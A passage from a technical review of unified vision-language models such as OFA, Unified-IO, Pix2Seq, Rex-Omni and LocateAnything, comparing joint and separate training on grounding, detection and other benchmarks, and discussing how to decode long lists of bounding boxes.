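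Fine-tuning OFA on grounding alone greatly improved its scores. *Shikra* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists results for OFA-Large before any fine-tuning. The model scored 83.67 on RefCOCO testA, against 92.93 after fine-tuning. On the RefCOCOg test set, which has longer descriptions, it scored 67.58, against 86.55 after. Unfamiliarity with the task doesn't explain the lower scores, because OFA's pretraining had already included training examples from both datasets, alongside seven other tasks.

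Later in 2022, an Alibaba team that included most of OFA's authors tested more directly how much performance is lost when tasks share weights. In *OFASys*, Bai, Men and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 15 copies of a 186-million-parameter model on one task each. They also trained two models on 17 tasks at once, including speech, video and human motion tasks. One had 270 million parameters, and the other had 455 million because it used separate layers for different kinds of data.

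| Task | 15 separate copies | One model | One model with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 77.3 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| RefCOCO | 88.1 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet | 83.3 | 72.6 | 79.0 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 134.8 | 122.6 | 125.2 |
| Text summarisation | 34.2 | 34.7 | 34.0 |

Bai and colleagues reported that the larger single model kept 95 percent of the copies' average performance with 16 percent of their parameters, but it scored 5 or 6 points lower on VQA and RefCOCO. The smaller single model lost 8 to 11 points on VQA, RefCOCO and ImageNet, though it had to handle several more kinds of data than OFA.

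So OFA's headline results are good evidence that these tasks can share an architecture and a starting point, but not that one model can do all of them at that level. The starting point was useful in a contest that required a box as the answer to a question. *Second Place Solution of WSDM2023 Toloka Visual Question Answering Challenge* (2024) describes how one team recast the task as OFA's grounding task and fine-tuned the model without needing a new output layer. The team still added a post-processing stage to combine the boxes from several models.

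### Where the benchmarks stand now

Scores on RefCOCO testA have barely moved since OFA. These all use the same metric:

| Model | Year | RefCOCO testA |
|---|---|---|
| OFA, fine-tuned | 2022 | 94.03 |
| UNINEXT-H, a specialist | 2023 | 94.33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model | 2024 | 93.6 |
| LocateAnything-3B, a grounding model | 2026 | 94.04 |

The last figure comes from Talha's measurement in *LOCUS* (2026). The figure from *Qwen2-VL* (2024) is for a general model without separate fine-tuning, so general models had nearly closed the gap by 2024.

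The largest general models score at a similar level. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on RefCOCO of 95.1 for Qwen3.7-Max and 93.6 for GPT-6 Astra. F1 penalises both missed objects and surplus boxes, so these scores aren't directly comparable with OFA's accuracy.

Scores probably can't rise much further. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024) documents descriptions that fit several objects, descriptions that don't match their object and boxes in the wrong place. Talha also found that 46.9 percent of the test examples in the three RefCOCO datasets refer to an object that appears in the training data of one of the other two. Many later models trained on all three together. Wang and colleagues removed validation and test images from OFA's pretraining data, so its score may be less inflated by this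 overlap than some of those above it.

Models still differ a lot when the boxes have to be precise. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a predicted box of the right size still counts as correct if it is off sideways by a third of its width, or 67 pixels for a box 200 pixels wide. At 0.95, it can be off by only 5 pixels. At this stricter threshold, Qwen3.7-Max falls to 45.6 and GPT-6 Astra to 37.1, while the 4-billion-parameter GroundAnything model scores 78.6. Because the labels contain errors, some of this difference may reflect how closely each model reproduces the annotators' habits.

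On the other benchmarks, later models soon passed OFA. PaLI-X, with 55 billion parameters, reached 86.1 on VQA by 2023. *X²-VLM* (2022) reports better results than OFA on RefCOCO+ and on BLEU-4, a caption metric based on shared runs of up to four words. The model predicts boxes from a dedicated output feature, so high accuracy doesn't require writing them as tokens. GLUE had little room for improvement even in 2022, when DeBERTa already scored above 90 on five of the six tasks.

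### From OFA to Qwen-VL

OFA's most important successor is Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. Five of OFA's ten authors worked on the first version, described in *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). It combines a 7.7-billion-parameter language model, a 1.9-billion-parameter image encoder and a small adapter that compresses each image to 256 vectors. The language model processes these vectors along with the text.

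Qwen-VL kept OFA's idea of writing every answer as a sequence and training on many tasks together. It dropped the image codes, so it can't generate pictures. It also replaced the location tokens with ordinary digits, so it writes the hydrant's box as "(156,125),(468,500)", with markers at each end to show that this is a box.

Chen and colleagues had compared the two ways of writing boxes earlier that year by training two versions of the Shikra model on the same grounding data, one with location tokens and one with digits. Digits did better on all eight test sets, by about half a point on RefCOCO testA and about 3 points on the hardest set. But digits take more tokens. OFA needs four tokens for a box, while the Qwen-based model that Talha tested needs about 18.

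Qwen-VL used one set of weights for its reported results on VQA and RefCOCO. It scored 79.5 on VQA and 92.26 on RefCOCO testA, both slightly below OFA's fine-tuned copies. Its RefCOCO score was almost 9 points above that of OFA-Large without fine-tuning. But Qwen-VL had about 20 times as many parameters as OFA-Large, and its cleaned pretraining data contained 1.4 billion image-text pairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new design alone.

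Later versions still give boxes as text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes a RefCOCO prompt for locating every object that matches a description and reporting the coordinates in JSON, a common text format for data. GroundAnything, released in September 2026, still uses location tokens, with 1,000 of them in the same vocabulary as its words.

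## Can one set of weights do every task without separate fine-tuning?

OFA's best results came from 15 separately fine-tuned copies. A year earlier, Cho and colleagues had measured how much performance VL-T5, a 220-million-parameter model, would lose if one copy handled all its tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of seven tasks, then fine-tuned a single copy on all seven, taking a batch from each task in turn.

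| Task | Seven copies | One model |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| GQA, another question-answering test | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| NLVR², true or false statements about two images | 73.6 | 71.6 |
| RefCOCOg, referring expressions | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| VCR, multiple-choice questions that need common sense | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 116.1 | 110.8 |
| Multi30K, translating captions into German, BLEU | 38.6 | 37.6 |

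The single model's scores were about 2.7 percent lower on average, but it replaced 1.54 billion parameters with 220 million.

The shared output format caused almost none of this loss. Cho and colleagues also trained a joint model with seven output heads, which added 172 million parameters. After five passes through the data, it scored 68.5 on VQA and 110.9 on captions, while the joint model with one output layer scored 68.3 and 110.6. So the loss probably came from sharing the rest of the network, or from the training schedule. The single-output-layer model's 68.3 on VQA was above the separate copy's 67.9, but in the final comparison, after 20 passes, it scored 67.2.

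### How Unified-IO learned 95 datasets

All seven of VL-T5's tasks have text outputs. With Unified-IO, Lu and colleagues tried to use one set of weights for tasks that output boxes, depth maps and images as well as text. They trained four versions, from 71 million to 2.9 billion parameters, each in two stages of 500,000 steps.

In the first stage, Lu and colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens in a text, or 75 percent of the patches in an image, and trained the model to restore them. If an image came with a caption, the model could use one to help restore the other.

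The second stage used 95 datasets from 62 public sources, with many tasks mixed in every batch. Lu and colleagues divided them into eight groups:

| Group | Datasets | Share of examples | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image synthesis | 14 | 43.0% | 18.7% |
| Sparse labelling (boxes and joints) | 10 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Dense labelling (depth, normals and masks) | 6 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Image classification | 9 | 16.8% | 12.5% |
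| Image captioning | 7 | 23.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision and language (mainly VQA) | 16 | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Language tasks | 31 | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| Restoring damaged text | 2 | Not counted | 12.5% |

The sampling rates stop the largest datasets from dominating. Within a group, the rate is proportional to the square root of a dataset's size, so a dataset 100 times larger than another supplies only 10 times as many examples.

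Examples from small datasets therefore repeat often. The largest model processed 1,024 examples per step, for a total of 512 million in the second stage. About 2.2 million of these (0.43 percent) were for depth estimation, whose dataset has only 48,000 examples. On average, the model processed each depth example about 46 times and each caption collected from the web fewer than two times.

Lu and colleagues then tested the model without fine-tuning it for any benchmark. The results aren't zero-shot, because the second stage included training data for the same tasks, often from the same datasets.

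### What the GRIT score measures

The main test was *GRIT* (Gupta, Marten and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark designed for general vision systems. It has seven tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. Each score averages results on images from common training datasets and from less familiar sources.

Localization, for example, requires a box around every object of a given category. The score is the total IoU of the matched boxes, divided by the number of predicted boxes plus the number of missed objects. If an image contains two hydrants and the model draws three boxes, two of which match with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

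The table compares the largest Unified-IO model with the next best system overall, GPV-2, and with the best rival listed for each task. GPV-2 is the successor to GPV-1 and uses an object detector.

| Task | Basis of the score | GPV-2 | Best rival | Unified-IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorization of a boxed object | Correct label | 55.1 | 55.1 (GPV-2) | 60.8 |
| Localization | IoU, as above | 53.6 | 53.6 (GPV-2) | 67.1 |
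| VQA | Agreement with people's answers | 63.2 | 72.4 (OFA) | 74.5 |
| Referring expressions | IoU above 0.5 | 52.1 | 61.7 (OFA) | 78.9 |
| Segmentation | IoU near the outlines of objects | None | 26.2 (Mask R-CNN) | 56.5 |
| Human joints | Distance from the true joints, relative to body size | None | 70.6 (Mask R-CNN) | 67.7 |
| Surface normals | Pixels within 11.25 degrees | None | 50.5 (a specialist) | 44.3 |
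| Average | | 32.0 | 55.7 | 64.3 |

Unified-IO's overall score is twice GPV-2's, but GRIT counts a task that a model doesn't support as zero. GPV-2 supports only four of the seven. On those four, the averages are:

$$\text{GPV-2: } \frac{55.1 + 53.6 + 63.2 + 52.1}{4} = 56.0$$

$$\text{Unified-IO: } \frac{60.8 + 67.1 + 74.5 + 78.9}{4} = 70.3$$

Unified-IO's lead over GPV-2 shrinks from 32.3 points to 14.3 when the three tasks that GPV-2 can't do are excluded. Those tasks account for about three-quarters of the overall lead. Counting them is a reasonable way to measure range, but it doesn't show that Unified-IO is twice as accurate as GPV-2.

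Unified-IO also had about eight times as many parameters as GPV-2. Its 241-million-parameter version, which is smaller than GPV-2, averaged 61.0 on the same four tasks in GRIT's development set, compared with 55.8 for GPV-2. The smaller version was slightly behind GPV-2 on categorization and VQA, and its lead came from the two tasks that require bounding boxes.

GRIT allows a team to enter a separate model for each task. A team that combined the best rival for every task would have scored about 56, still below Unified-IO. (OFA's scores are from the development set, where Unified-IO scored within a point of its test results.) But these rivals weren't the strongest specialists available. Mask R-CNN recognises only COCO's 80 categories, so it scores very poorly at segmenting other objects. Mask R-CNN and the surface normal specialist beat Unified-IO at the jobs they were designed for, estimating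 joints and normals respectively.

Without separate fine-tuning, OFA's multitask checkpoint scored a surprisingly low 22.6 on categorization, while CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 48.1. But the same OFA weights beat the larger, 776-million-parameter Unified-IO on VQA, 72.4 to 67.4. For categorization, GRIT supplies a box and a list of possible labels. OFA had learned to describe boxed regions in free-form text, whereas Unified-IO had trained on 6 million examples of categorizing boxed objects. OFA may well have recognised many of the objects but not given the answer in the required form.

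### Results against fine-tuned models

Lu and colleagues also tested Unified-IO on 16 other benchmarks, mostly against models that had specialised in one task or had been fine-tuned for it. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Unified-IO | Best single-task or fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 79.1 | 91.0 (CoCa) |
| Places365, scene classification | 53.2 | 60.3 (MAE) |
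| VQA | 77.9 | 82.3 (CoCa) |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 122.3 | 145.3 (OFA) |
| NYUv2 depth, error in metres (lower is better) | 0.385 | 0.330 (BinsFormer) |
| BoolQ, yes or no questions about a text | 79.7 | 92.4 (ST-MoE) |
| A-OKVQA, questions that need outside knowledge | 45.2 | 38.1 (GPV-2) |
| VizWiz grounding, marking the evidence for an answer | 65.0 | 27.3 (MAC-Caps) |
| Swig, identifying an activity and its participants | 49.8 | 39.6 (JSL) |

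Unified-IO beat the best listed rival on five of the 16 benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on visual entailment. It lost most clearly on benchmarks where many teams had competed for years. Its wins on A-OKVQA and VizWiz grounding are weak evidence that joint training beats specialisation, because both benchmarks dated from 2022 and specialists had had little time to improve on them. The rival on A-OKVQA, GPV-2, was also a general model.

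### Were the gaps due to missing tricks?

Lu and colleagues had not expected to match the specialists. They noted that they had omitted task-specific tricks that often improve results considerably, such as altering colours, flipping images horizontally, softening the training labels and optimising directly for CIDEr.

OFA scored 145.3 on captions without CIDEr training, so the absence of that training can't explain Unified-IO's 23-point gap. A more likely cause is that Unified-IO was trained on several caption datasets with different styles, and CIDEr rewards the COCO style. Lu and colleagues suggested adding a tag to specify the style. VL-T5 also lost the most on captions when its tasks shared weights.

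The explanation is more plausible for ImageNet, where training on altered images usually helps. OFA-Large, which trained on blended images, reached 85.6 with far fewer parameters than Unified-IO. But Lu and colleagues left such tuning for future work, so it's unclear how much of the 12-point gap it would have closed. For the language benchmarks, they also blamed model size, since the best language models had over 100 billion parameters.

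Adding the tricks would also reintroduce some of the task-specific engineering that unified models were supposed to avoid. Flipping a photograph is harmless if the label is "fire hydrant", but it makes "the man on the left" refer to the wrong man. Somebody would have to decide which tricks are safe for each of the 95 datasets.

### Unified-IO 2 adds sound, video and action

*Unified-IO 2* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to video, sound and robot actions. The model writes robot commands as text, such as "move ahead". It generates about four seconds of sound as 512 codes, which represent a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time. Images take 1,024 codes instead of 256.

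The largest version of Unified-IO 2 has 6.8 billion parameters. It trained on 1 billion image-text pairs, 180 million video clips and other unlabelled data, then on 220 tasks from more than 120 datasets.

Adding more kinds of data made training less stable. With image generation alone, the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, stabilized. Adding text made them slightly larger, and adding video made them grow uncontrollably. When the largest model trained on all the kinds of data, its loss exploded after 350,000 steps.

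One cause was the attention layers. To decide how much token $i$ should use token $j$, a transformer multiplies a query vector $q_i$ by a key vector $k_j$ to get a score, then converts the scores into weights:

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad s_{i,j} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

With two tokens and scores of 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With scores of 40 and 20, the first weight is almost exactly 1 and the second almost 0. Small changes to the scores then barely affect the output, so the training gradients are very small. Image and sound data produced extremely large scores like these.

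Lu and colleagues made several changes:

- They normalised the queries and keys before multiplying them, which keeps the scores moderate.
- The component that compresses earlier video frames and sound clips still produced extreme scores, so there they used cosine attention, which compares only the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths.
- They changed how the model represents positions, using separate row and column positions for images and sound.
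- They computed attention scores with more numerical precision.
- They froze the pretrained image and sound encoders until the end of training, because updating both at once could also cause instability.

With these changes, the loss stayed stable for all three sizes of the model.

Unified-IO 2 scored 67.0 on GRIT, 2.7 points more than its predecessor. Three-quarters of the improvement came from categorization, which rose from 60.8 to 75.2. Scores on VQA and referring expressions each fell by 3.4 points, although Unified-IO 2 had more than twice as many parameters. The VQA drop was on questions from unfamiliar sources.

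The surface normal score rose by only 0.4 points, to 44.7, despite the finer image codes. The earlier hope that a better image tokenizer would raise this score considerably was not met with this tokenizer.

Against specialists and fine-tuned models, the results were again mixed:

| Task | Unified-IO 2 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 125.4 | 149.1 |
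| RefCOCO | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Robot manipulation, success rate | 56.3 | 72.6 |
| 3D detection of single objects, AP | 42.4 | 50.8 |
| Matching a picture to its prompt | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Classifying actions with sound | 89.3 | 85.0 |

The specialist robot model received information about individual objects. A version that received only images, as Unified-IO 2 did, succeeded 42.5 percent of the time. In image generation, Unified-IO 2 followed prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Lu and colleagues acknowledged that its pictures weren't as good.

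Depth was a clear failure, with an error of 0.623 compared with 0.385 for the first Unified-IO. Fine-tuning on depth alone reduced the error to 0.423, which shows that the same network could do much better than it did after joint training. Lu and colleagues blamed the data format. They had divided each depth map by the largest depth in its dataset, so a medium grey might mean 5 metres in one dataset and 40 in another, and the prompt didn't specify which scale to use. The first Unified-IO avoided this problem because it had only one depth dataset. Sharing weights hurt here because the training data paired the same instruction with conflicting answers, which more parameters alone would not fix.

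Later joint models have come much closer to specialists. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation* that SenseNova-Vision, which has no task-specific heads, leads on tasks such as detection and reading text, and comes close to the best specialists on depth, segmentation and 3D geometry.

### Joint and separate training on the same data

Comparing a unified model with the best available rival can't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the models also differ in size, data and tuning. Training the same network once on all tasks together and once on each task separately is more informative.

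Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, did this with GenCeption, a 14-billion-parameter video generator adapted to vision tasks. It uses one loss and text instructions for all tasks, but it produces its whole output in one pass rather than autoregressively.

| Task | Separate models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth error, Sintel | 0.130 | 0.156 |
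| Depth error, KITTI | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Camera position error, Sintel | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Surface normal error, Sintel | 29.7° | 29.3° |
| Surface normal error, Hi4D | 10.99° | 11.47° |
| Foreground segmentation error, video | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| Segmentation from descriptions, MeViS (higher is better) | 70.0 | 69.0 |

Joint training clearly helped foreground segmentation and hurt some of the depth and camera results. It severely damaged the estimation of 3D human keypoints, and including that task also harmed others. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the tokens they added for coordinates, which the video generator had never used. The other tasks express their answers as images, which the generator already produced.

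Closely related tasks seem to share weights more easily. *Beyond Discrete Tokens* (2026) compares one model with four specialists at measuring the heart in ultrasound images. The joint model was more accurate on all four measurements, with an average error of 1.16 millimetres on one wall thickness, compared with 1.27 for the specialist. *Saliency-R1* (2025) reports equal or slightly better results from one model on three variants of the task of finding the most noticeable objects in an image. In document parsing, *dots.ocr* (2025) found that a specialist was marginally better at detecting page elements, while the joint model was better at reading them and identifying how they relate.

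Adding images and sound to a language model needn't damage its language skills. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) compares text-only, vision-only and joint models of the same size. The joint model was trained on the same text and vision data as the other two, for the same number of passes, and showed no loss in language and improvements in vision. In a less controlled comparison, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists the larger of its two multimodal models below its text-only counterpart on 10 of 12 text benchmarks. Most of the differences are small, such as 85.9 against 86.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but on one long-document test the multimodal model scored 57.0 against 62.0.

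In the Qwen3-Omni experiment, the joint model was trained on all of each specialist's data plus the data from the others. When the total amount of training is fixed, each added task leaves less for the rest. *ExpVG* (2025) tested this by training one model on grounding and VQA data and another on grounding data alone, with examples repeated so that both training sets were the same size. The grounding-only model was better at grounding, even though its extra examples were only repeats.

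## Why is it hard to list every object one token at a time?

Most grounding benchmarks require a single box, but object detection requires one for every object in an image, and there may be none or several hundred. Writing the boxes out one token at a time causes problems with order, length and repetition that a dedicated detector largely avoids.

A dedicated detector computes a large, fixed number of candidate boxes in parallel and scores each one. Suppose three of the candidates for the hydrant photograph are a good box with a score of 0.95, a slightly shifted copy with 0.90 and a yellow sign with 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 removes the sign. Non-maximum suppression then removes the copy because it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same category, leaving one box for the hydrant. Users can lower the threshold to find more objects, but this also produces more false alarms.

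*Improving Token-based Object Detection with Video* (Singh and Ray, 2025) describes two drawbacks of detectors that generate many candidates and then filter them. Nearly all the candidates are background, which unbalances training, and the filtering rules are hand-written rather than learned. DETR, a transformer detector from 2020, avoids one such filtering step, non-maximum suppression, by training a fixed set of query vectors to find at most one object each, but it still has separate heads for boxes and categories.

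### How Pix2Seq writes a list

Pix2Seq outputs five tokens for each object (top, left, bottom, right and category), without using candidates or heads. After the last object, it outputs an end token. For the hydrant and the man, the output might be "125, 156, 500, 468, hydrant, 40, 120, 420, 610, person, end".

A list of $n$ objects therefore takes $5n + 1$ tokens. An image with five objects takes 26 tokens and one with 200 takes 1,001, or about 39 times as many decoding steps, whereas a dedicated detector does nearly the same work for both. Singh and Ray note that Pix2Seq's software stops at 512 tokens by default, enough for 102 objects. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that decoding was too slow to process crowded scenes in real time.

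The model must also list the objects in some order, even though they have no natural one. Ten objects can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and cross-entropy penalises a correct box at the wrong point in the list. Chen and colleagues tried sorting objects by size, by category and by distance from the corner of the image, but shuffling them every time an image appeared in training gave the best precision and recall (the share of true objects that the model finds). They suspected that a model trained on a fixed order has difficulty adding an object it missed earlier.

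Pix2Seq tended to output the end token before it had listed every object, probably because annotators had also missed objects in the training images and because some objects are hard to recognise. Making the end token less likely produced longer lists, but many of the extra boxes were wrong or repeated. Each of these stayed in the sequence and influenced the next box.

### Training on boxes that aren't there

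Chen and colleagues addressed this problem by adding wrong boxes to the training sequences. Some were real boxes, shifted or resized, and others were random boxes with random labels. They put these "noise objects" after the real ones until every image had 100 objects, or 500 tokens. The model is trained to label each noise object as "noise", but the loss ignores the object's coordinates, so the model learns to recognise bad boxes without learning to generate them.

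At test time, the model generates tokens until it has listed 100 objects. Code then replaces each "noise" label with the most likely real category and uses that category's probability as the box's score.

The table shows average precision on COCO for systems with the same image network (ResNet-50) and no extra detection data. Faster R-CNN is the detector that Mask R-CNN extends.

| Detector | All objects | Small objects | Large objects |
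|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.2 | 24.2 | 52.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with longer training and a better loss | 42.0 | 26.6 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 20.5 | 61.1 |
| Pix2Seq | 43.0 | 25.1 | 59.4 |

With a larger image network, DETR scored 44.9 and Pix2Seq scored 45.0. Pretraining on a bigger detection dataset and using a larger model raised Pix2Seq's best score to 50.0. DINO, a later detector based on DETR, reached 59.6.

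Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model with and without the noise objects. Adding them raised recall from 55.4 to 61.6, but average precision only from 43.7 to 44.5. The version without them already had a milder correction, a lower loss weight on the end token, so the noise objects may help slightly more than these figures suggest.

The remedy makes Pix2Seq's output much more like a dedicated detector's, with a fixed number of scored candidates that are mostly background. It also slows inference, because the model generates 500 tokens when an average COCO image, with 7 objects, needs only 36. Stopping at the end token would save most of that time but would presumably lower recall.

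Unified-IO writes boxes in the same way but was trained without noise objects. Lu and colleagues found that it often missed objects in cluttered images, and noted that Pix2Seq's training method, which they hadn't used, was a known solution. Unified-IO's output limit of 128 text tokens may also have contributed. If location tokens count towards that limit, the model has room for only about 25 labelled boxes.

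### Rewarding a complete list

By 2025, many general language models could output bounding boxes, but they did poorly on crowded scenes. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training method. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, and the list always has the correct length. The model therefore gets no practice at deciding when to stop or at continuing after its own mistakes.

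Their model, Rex-Omni, is a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with 1,000 location tokens. After ordinary training on 22 million images, Jiang and colleagues added a short stage of reinforcement learning on 66,000 examples. For each one, the model generates eight complete answers, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. For detection, the reward simplifies to

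$$r = \frac{2S}{m + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of true objects, $m$ is the number of predicted boxes and $S$ adds up the best IoU for each true object, counting zero if the category is wrong. For an image with two hydrants, three possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | S | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hydrants, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the first hydrant | 0.8 | 1 | 0.53 |
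| Both hydrants, then eight more copies of the first | 1.5 | 10 | 0.25 |

The reward thus penalises both stopping early and repeating entries, which cross-entropy on correct lists can't do. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that VLM-R1, another 2025 model, had a separate "length" reward to discourage extra boxes.

Jiang and colleagues tested Rex-Omni on COCO and on two harder datasets. Dense200 averages 91 objects per image, and VisDrone consists of drone photographs in which a typical object is about 31 by 32 pixels. The scores are F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

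| Model | COCO | Dense200 | VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, a dedicated detector | 69.8 | 36.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 0.8 | 31.5 |
| SEED1.5-VL | 71.3 | 76.9 | 55.9 |
| Rex-Omni before reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| Rex-Omni | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.6 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the COCO result as zero-shot, meaning that Rex-Omni didn't train on COCO's detection data. But it did train on RefCOCOg and on COCO's labels for human joints, which use images from the same collection. The test was also easier than real use because the prompts named only categories present in the image. Some dedicated detectors still score higher on COCO, including the largest version of DINO, which trained on COCO and reaches 75.6.

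Reinforcement learning helped mostly by improving the model's lists of objects. On VisDrone, deleting long runs of repeated boxes from the earlier version's output raised its F1 from 55.6 to 62.3, slightly above the final model. This test used the true number of objects to identify runaway lists, so it isn't a ready-made alternative to reinforcement learning. On Dense200, the earlier version often drew one huge box around the whole scene. Excluding these cases raised its score by about 15 points, compared with 3 for the final model. When both versions found the right objects, their boxes were almost equally precise.

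### Writing a whole box at once

Rex-Omni still slows down as the number of boxes grows. On one A100 GPU, it took less than 2 seconds for up to 29 boxes and more than 16 seconds for about 410. It names each category once and then lists all the boxes for it, so it used 5.1 tokens per box on Dense200, including punctuation. SEED1.5-VL, which writes coordinates without dedicated tokens, used 74.5.

Another way to save time is to predict several tokens in one step. *LocateAnything* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced parallel box decoding, which predicts all four coordinates of a box together. The model still predicts the boxes one after another, so each can depend on those before it. A list of 200 hydrants takes about 202 steps: one for the category, one per box and one to end the list.

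When a model predicts a box's four coordinates at once, they may not belong to the same object. Suppose the next box could be either of two neighbouring cars. A model that writes one token at a time picks a car with the first coordinate, and the other three follow from that choice. Coordinates predicted together can't depend on one another in this way, and in regular rows of objects LocateAnything sometimes drew a box between two of them. Its hybrid mode detects likely failures and rewrites only those boxes token by token. It flags a box if the format is broken, or if the best candidate for a coordinate has a probability below 0.7 and the top five candidates are spread over more than 8 percent of the image's width or height.

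Wang and colleagues compared the modes using models trained only on COCO. The F1 scores here are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training and decoding | Boxes per second | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, token by token | 3.9 | 50.1 |
| Box training, token by token | 3.9 | 52.1 |
| Box training, whole boxes | 16.9 | 49.6 |
| Box training, hybrid | 13.2 | 51.6 |

Training the model to predict whole boxes improved its accuracy even when it then generated them token by token. The full LocateAnything model, trained on 785 million boxes, scored 74.0 on Dense200 and 63.0 on VisDrone, close to Rex-Omni's scores. At the strict IoU threshold of 0.95, it scored 18.5 on Dense200, compared with 10.3 for Rex-Omni and 19.7 for Grounding DINO.

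In the same tests, on an H100 processor, LocateAnything wrote 12.7 boxes per second, Rex-Omni wrote 5.0, and Qwen3-VL-4B, which writes coordinates as digits, wrote 1.1. LocateAnything reached about 25 boxes per second in dense scenes, but even at that rate 200 objects would take about 8 seconds. These speeds depend heavily on the software. Jiang and colleagues' own timing of Rex-Omni works out to roughly 25 boxes per second for 410 boxes, even though it used an older processor. *OBB-PBD* (2026) extends parallel decoding to rotated boxes in aerial images, but reports that most grounding models still write one coordinate at a time.

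Wang and colleagues also found that sorting the boxes from left to right worked better than shuffling them, contrary to Pix2Seq's result. Parallel decoding may explain the difference, because in a random order the next box could be any remaining object, which makes the model more likely to mix up coordinates from different objects. Rex-Omni also sorts its boxes from left to right, so a fixed order can work for token-by-token models too.

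### Scenes with hundreds of objects

Repeated boxes return in the most crowded images. In *WinARDet*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Rex-Omni on aerial photographs and tested it on photographs with 200 to 2,000 objects. Over the first 400 boxes, the share of repeats rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. The model's attention shifted towards the coordinates it had already written, and each repeated box strengthened the pattern.

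One solution, WinAR, limits how much of the list the model can attend to. After every 300 tokens, a small network compresses the finished part into 8 vectors, keeping only 6 tokens at each end in full. The model then continues from this summary and the image.

| Model | F1 | Repeated boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Rex-Omni | 32.2 | 35.5% |
| Rex-Omni with further reinforcement learning | 32.0 | 35.1% |
| Rex-Omni with WinAR | 39.4 | 13.0% |
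| LocateAnything, token by token | 54.9 | 5.9% |
| LocateAnything with WinAR, token by token | 54.4 | 0.5% |
| LocateAnything, hybrid | 49.8 | 10.6% |
| LocateAnything, whole boxes | 26.2 | 14.9% |

Reinforcement learning, which had nearly eliminated repetition on VisDrone, didn't help here. Parallel decoding did even worse, with less than half the F1 of token-by-token decoding, so the fastest method is the least accurate in the scenes where speed matters most. LocateAnything rarely repeated itself with token-by-token decoding, even without WinAR. Long lists therefore don't always cause repetition loops, and LocateAnything's extra training on crowded images may have helped prevent them. The best F1 in this comparison was only about 55.

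### The missing confidence score

Pix2Seq could score a box by the probability of the category token that followed it, and training with noise objects helped that probability separate good boxes from bad. Rex-Omni writes the category before the boxes, so it can't score each box this way. Jiang and colleagues avoided average precision because language models often lack reliable confidence estimates. They reported F1 instead, and on COCO they gave each dedicated detector the threshold that maximised its score. Someone using Rex-Omni has no equivalent threshold to adjust, for example to catch every possible tumour while accepting some false alarms.

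One workaround is to query the model more than once. *Unravel* (2026), a system that builds a 3D scene from a photograph, requests all the boxes at once, then requests each object's box separately and compares the two. If they disagree, it samples several more boxes and keeps those that match at least one other. This takes extra time and can't catch errors when the model consistently picks the wrong object. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) addresses that kind of error without repeated sampling.

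Dedicated detectors' scores aren't fully trustworthy either. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) argues that the score mixes scale with meaning in detectors that accept any category name. But even a biased score can rank boxes, while a plain list of coordinates provides no ranking.

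## Does training on one task improve another?

Comparing a joint model with separate ones gives the net effect of sharing weights, but doesn't show which tasks helped or hurt the others. The usual test is to remove one task from the training mix, retrain the model and compare its scores on the remaining tasks. If captions get worse without detection, detection was presumably helping them.

### What to hold constant

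Suppose a model spends 20 of its 100 training steps on detection. To test whether detection helps the other tasks, researchers can remove it and train for only 80 steps, so that every other task gets the same amount of training as before. They can also remove detection but keep all 100 steps, which gives the other tasks 25 percent more training and tests whether detection was a better use of those 20 steps.

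The answers can differ. The comparison of training data in *ExpVG* also included a smaller run, which used the grounding examples without repeating them:

| Training data | RefCOCO validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grounding | 79.4 |
| Grounding and VQA | 81.6 |
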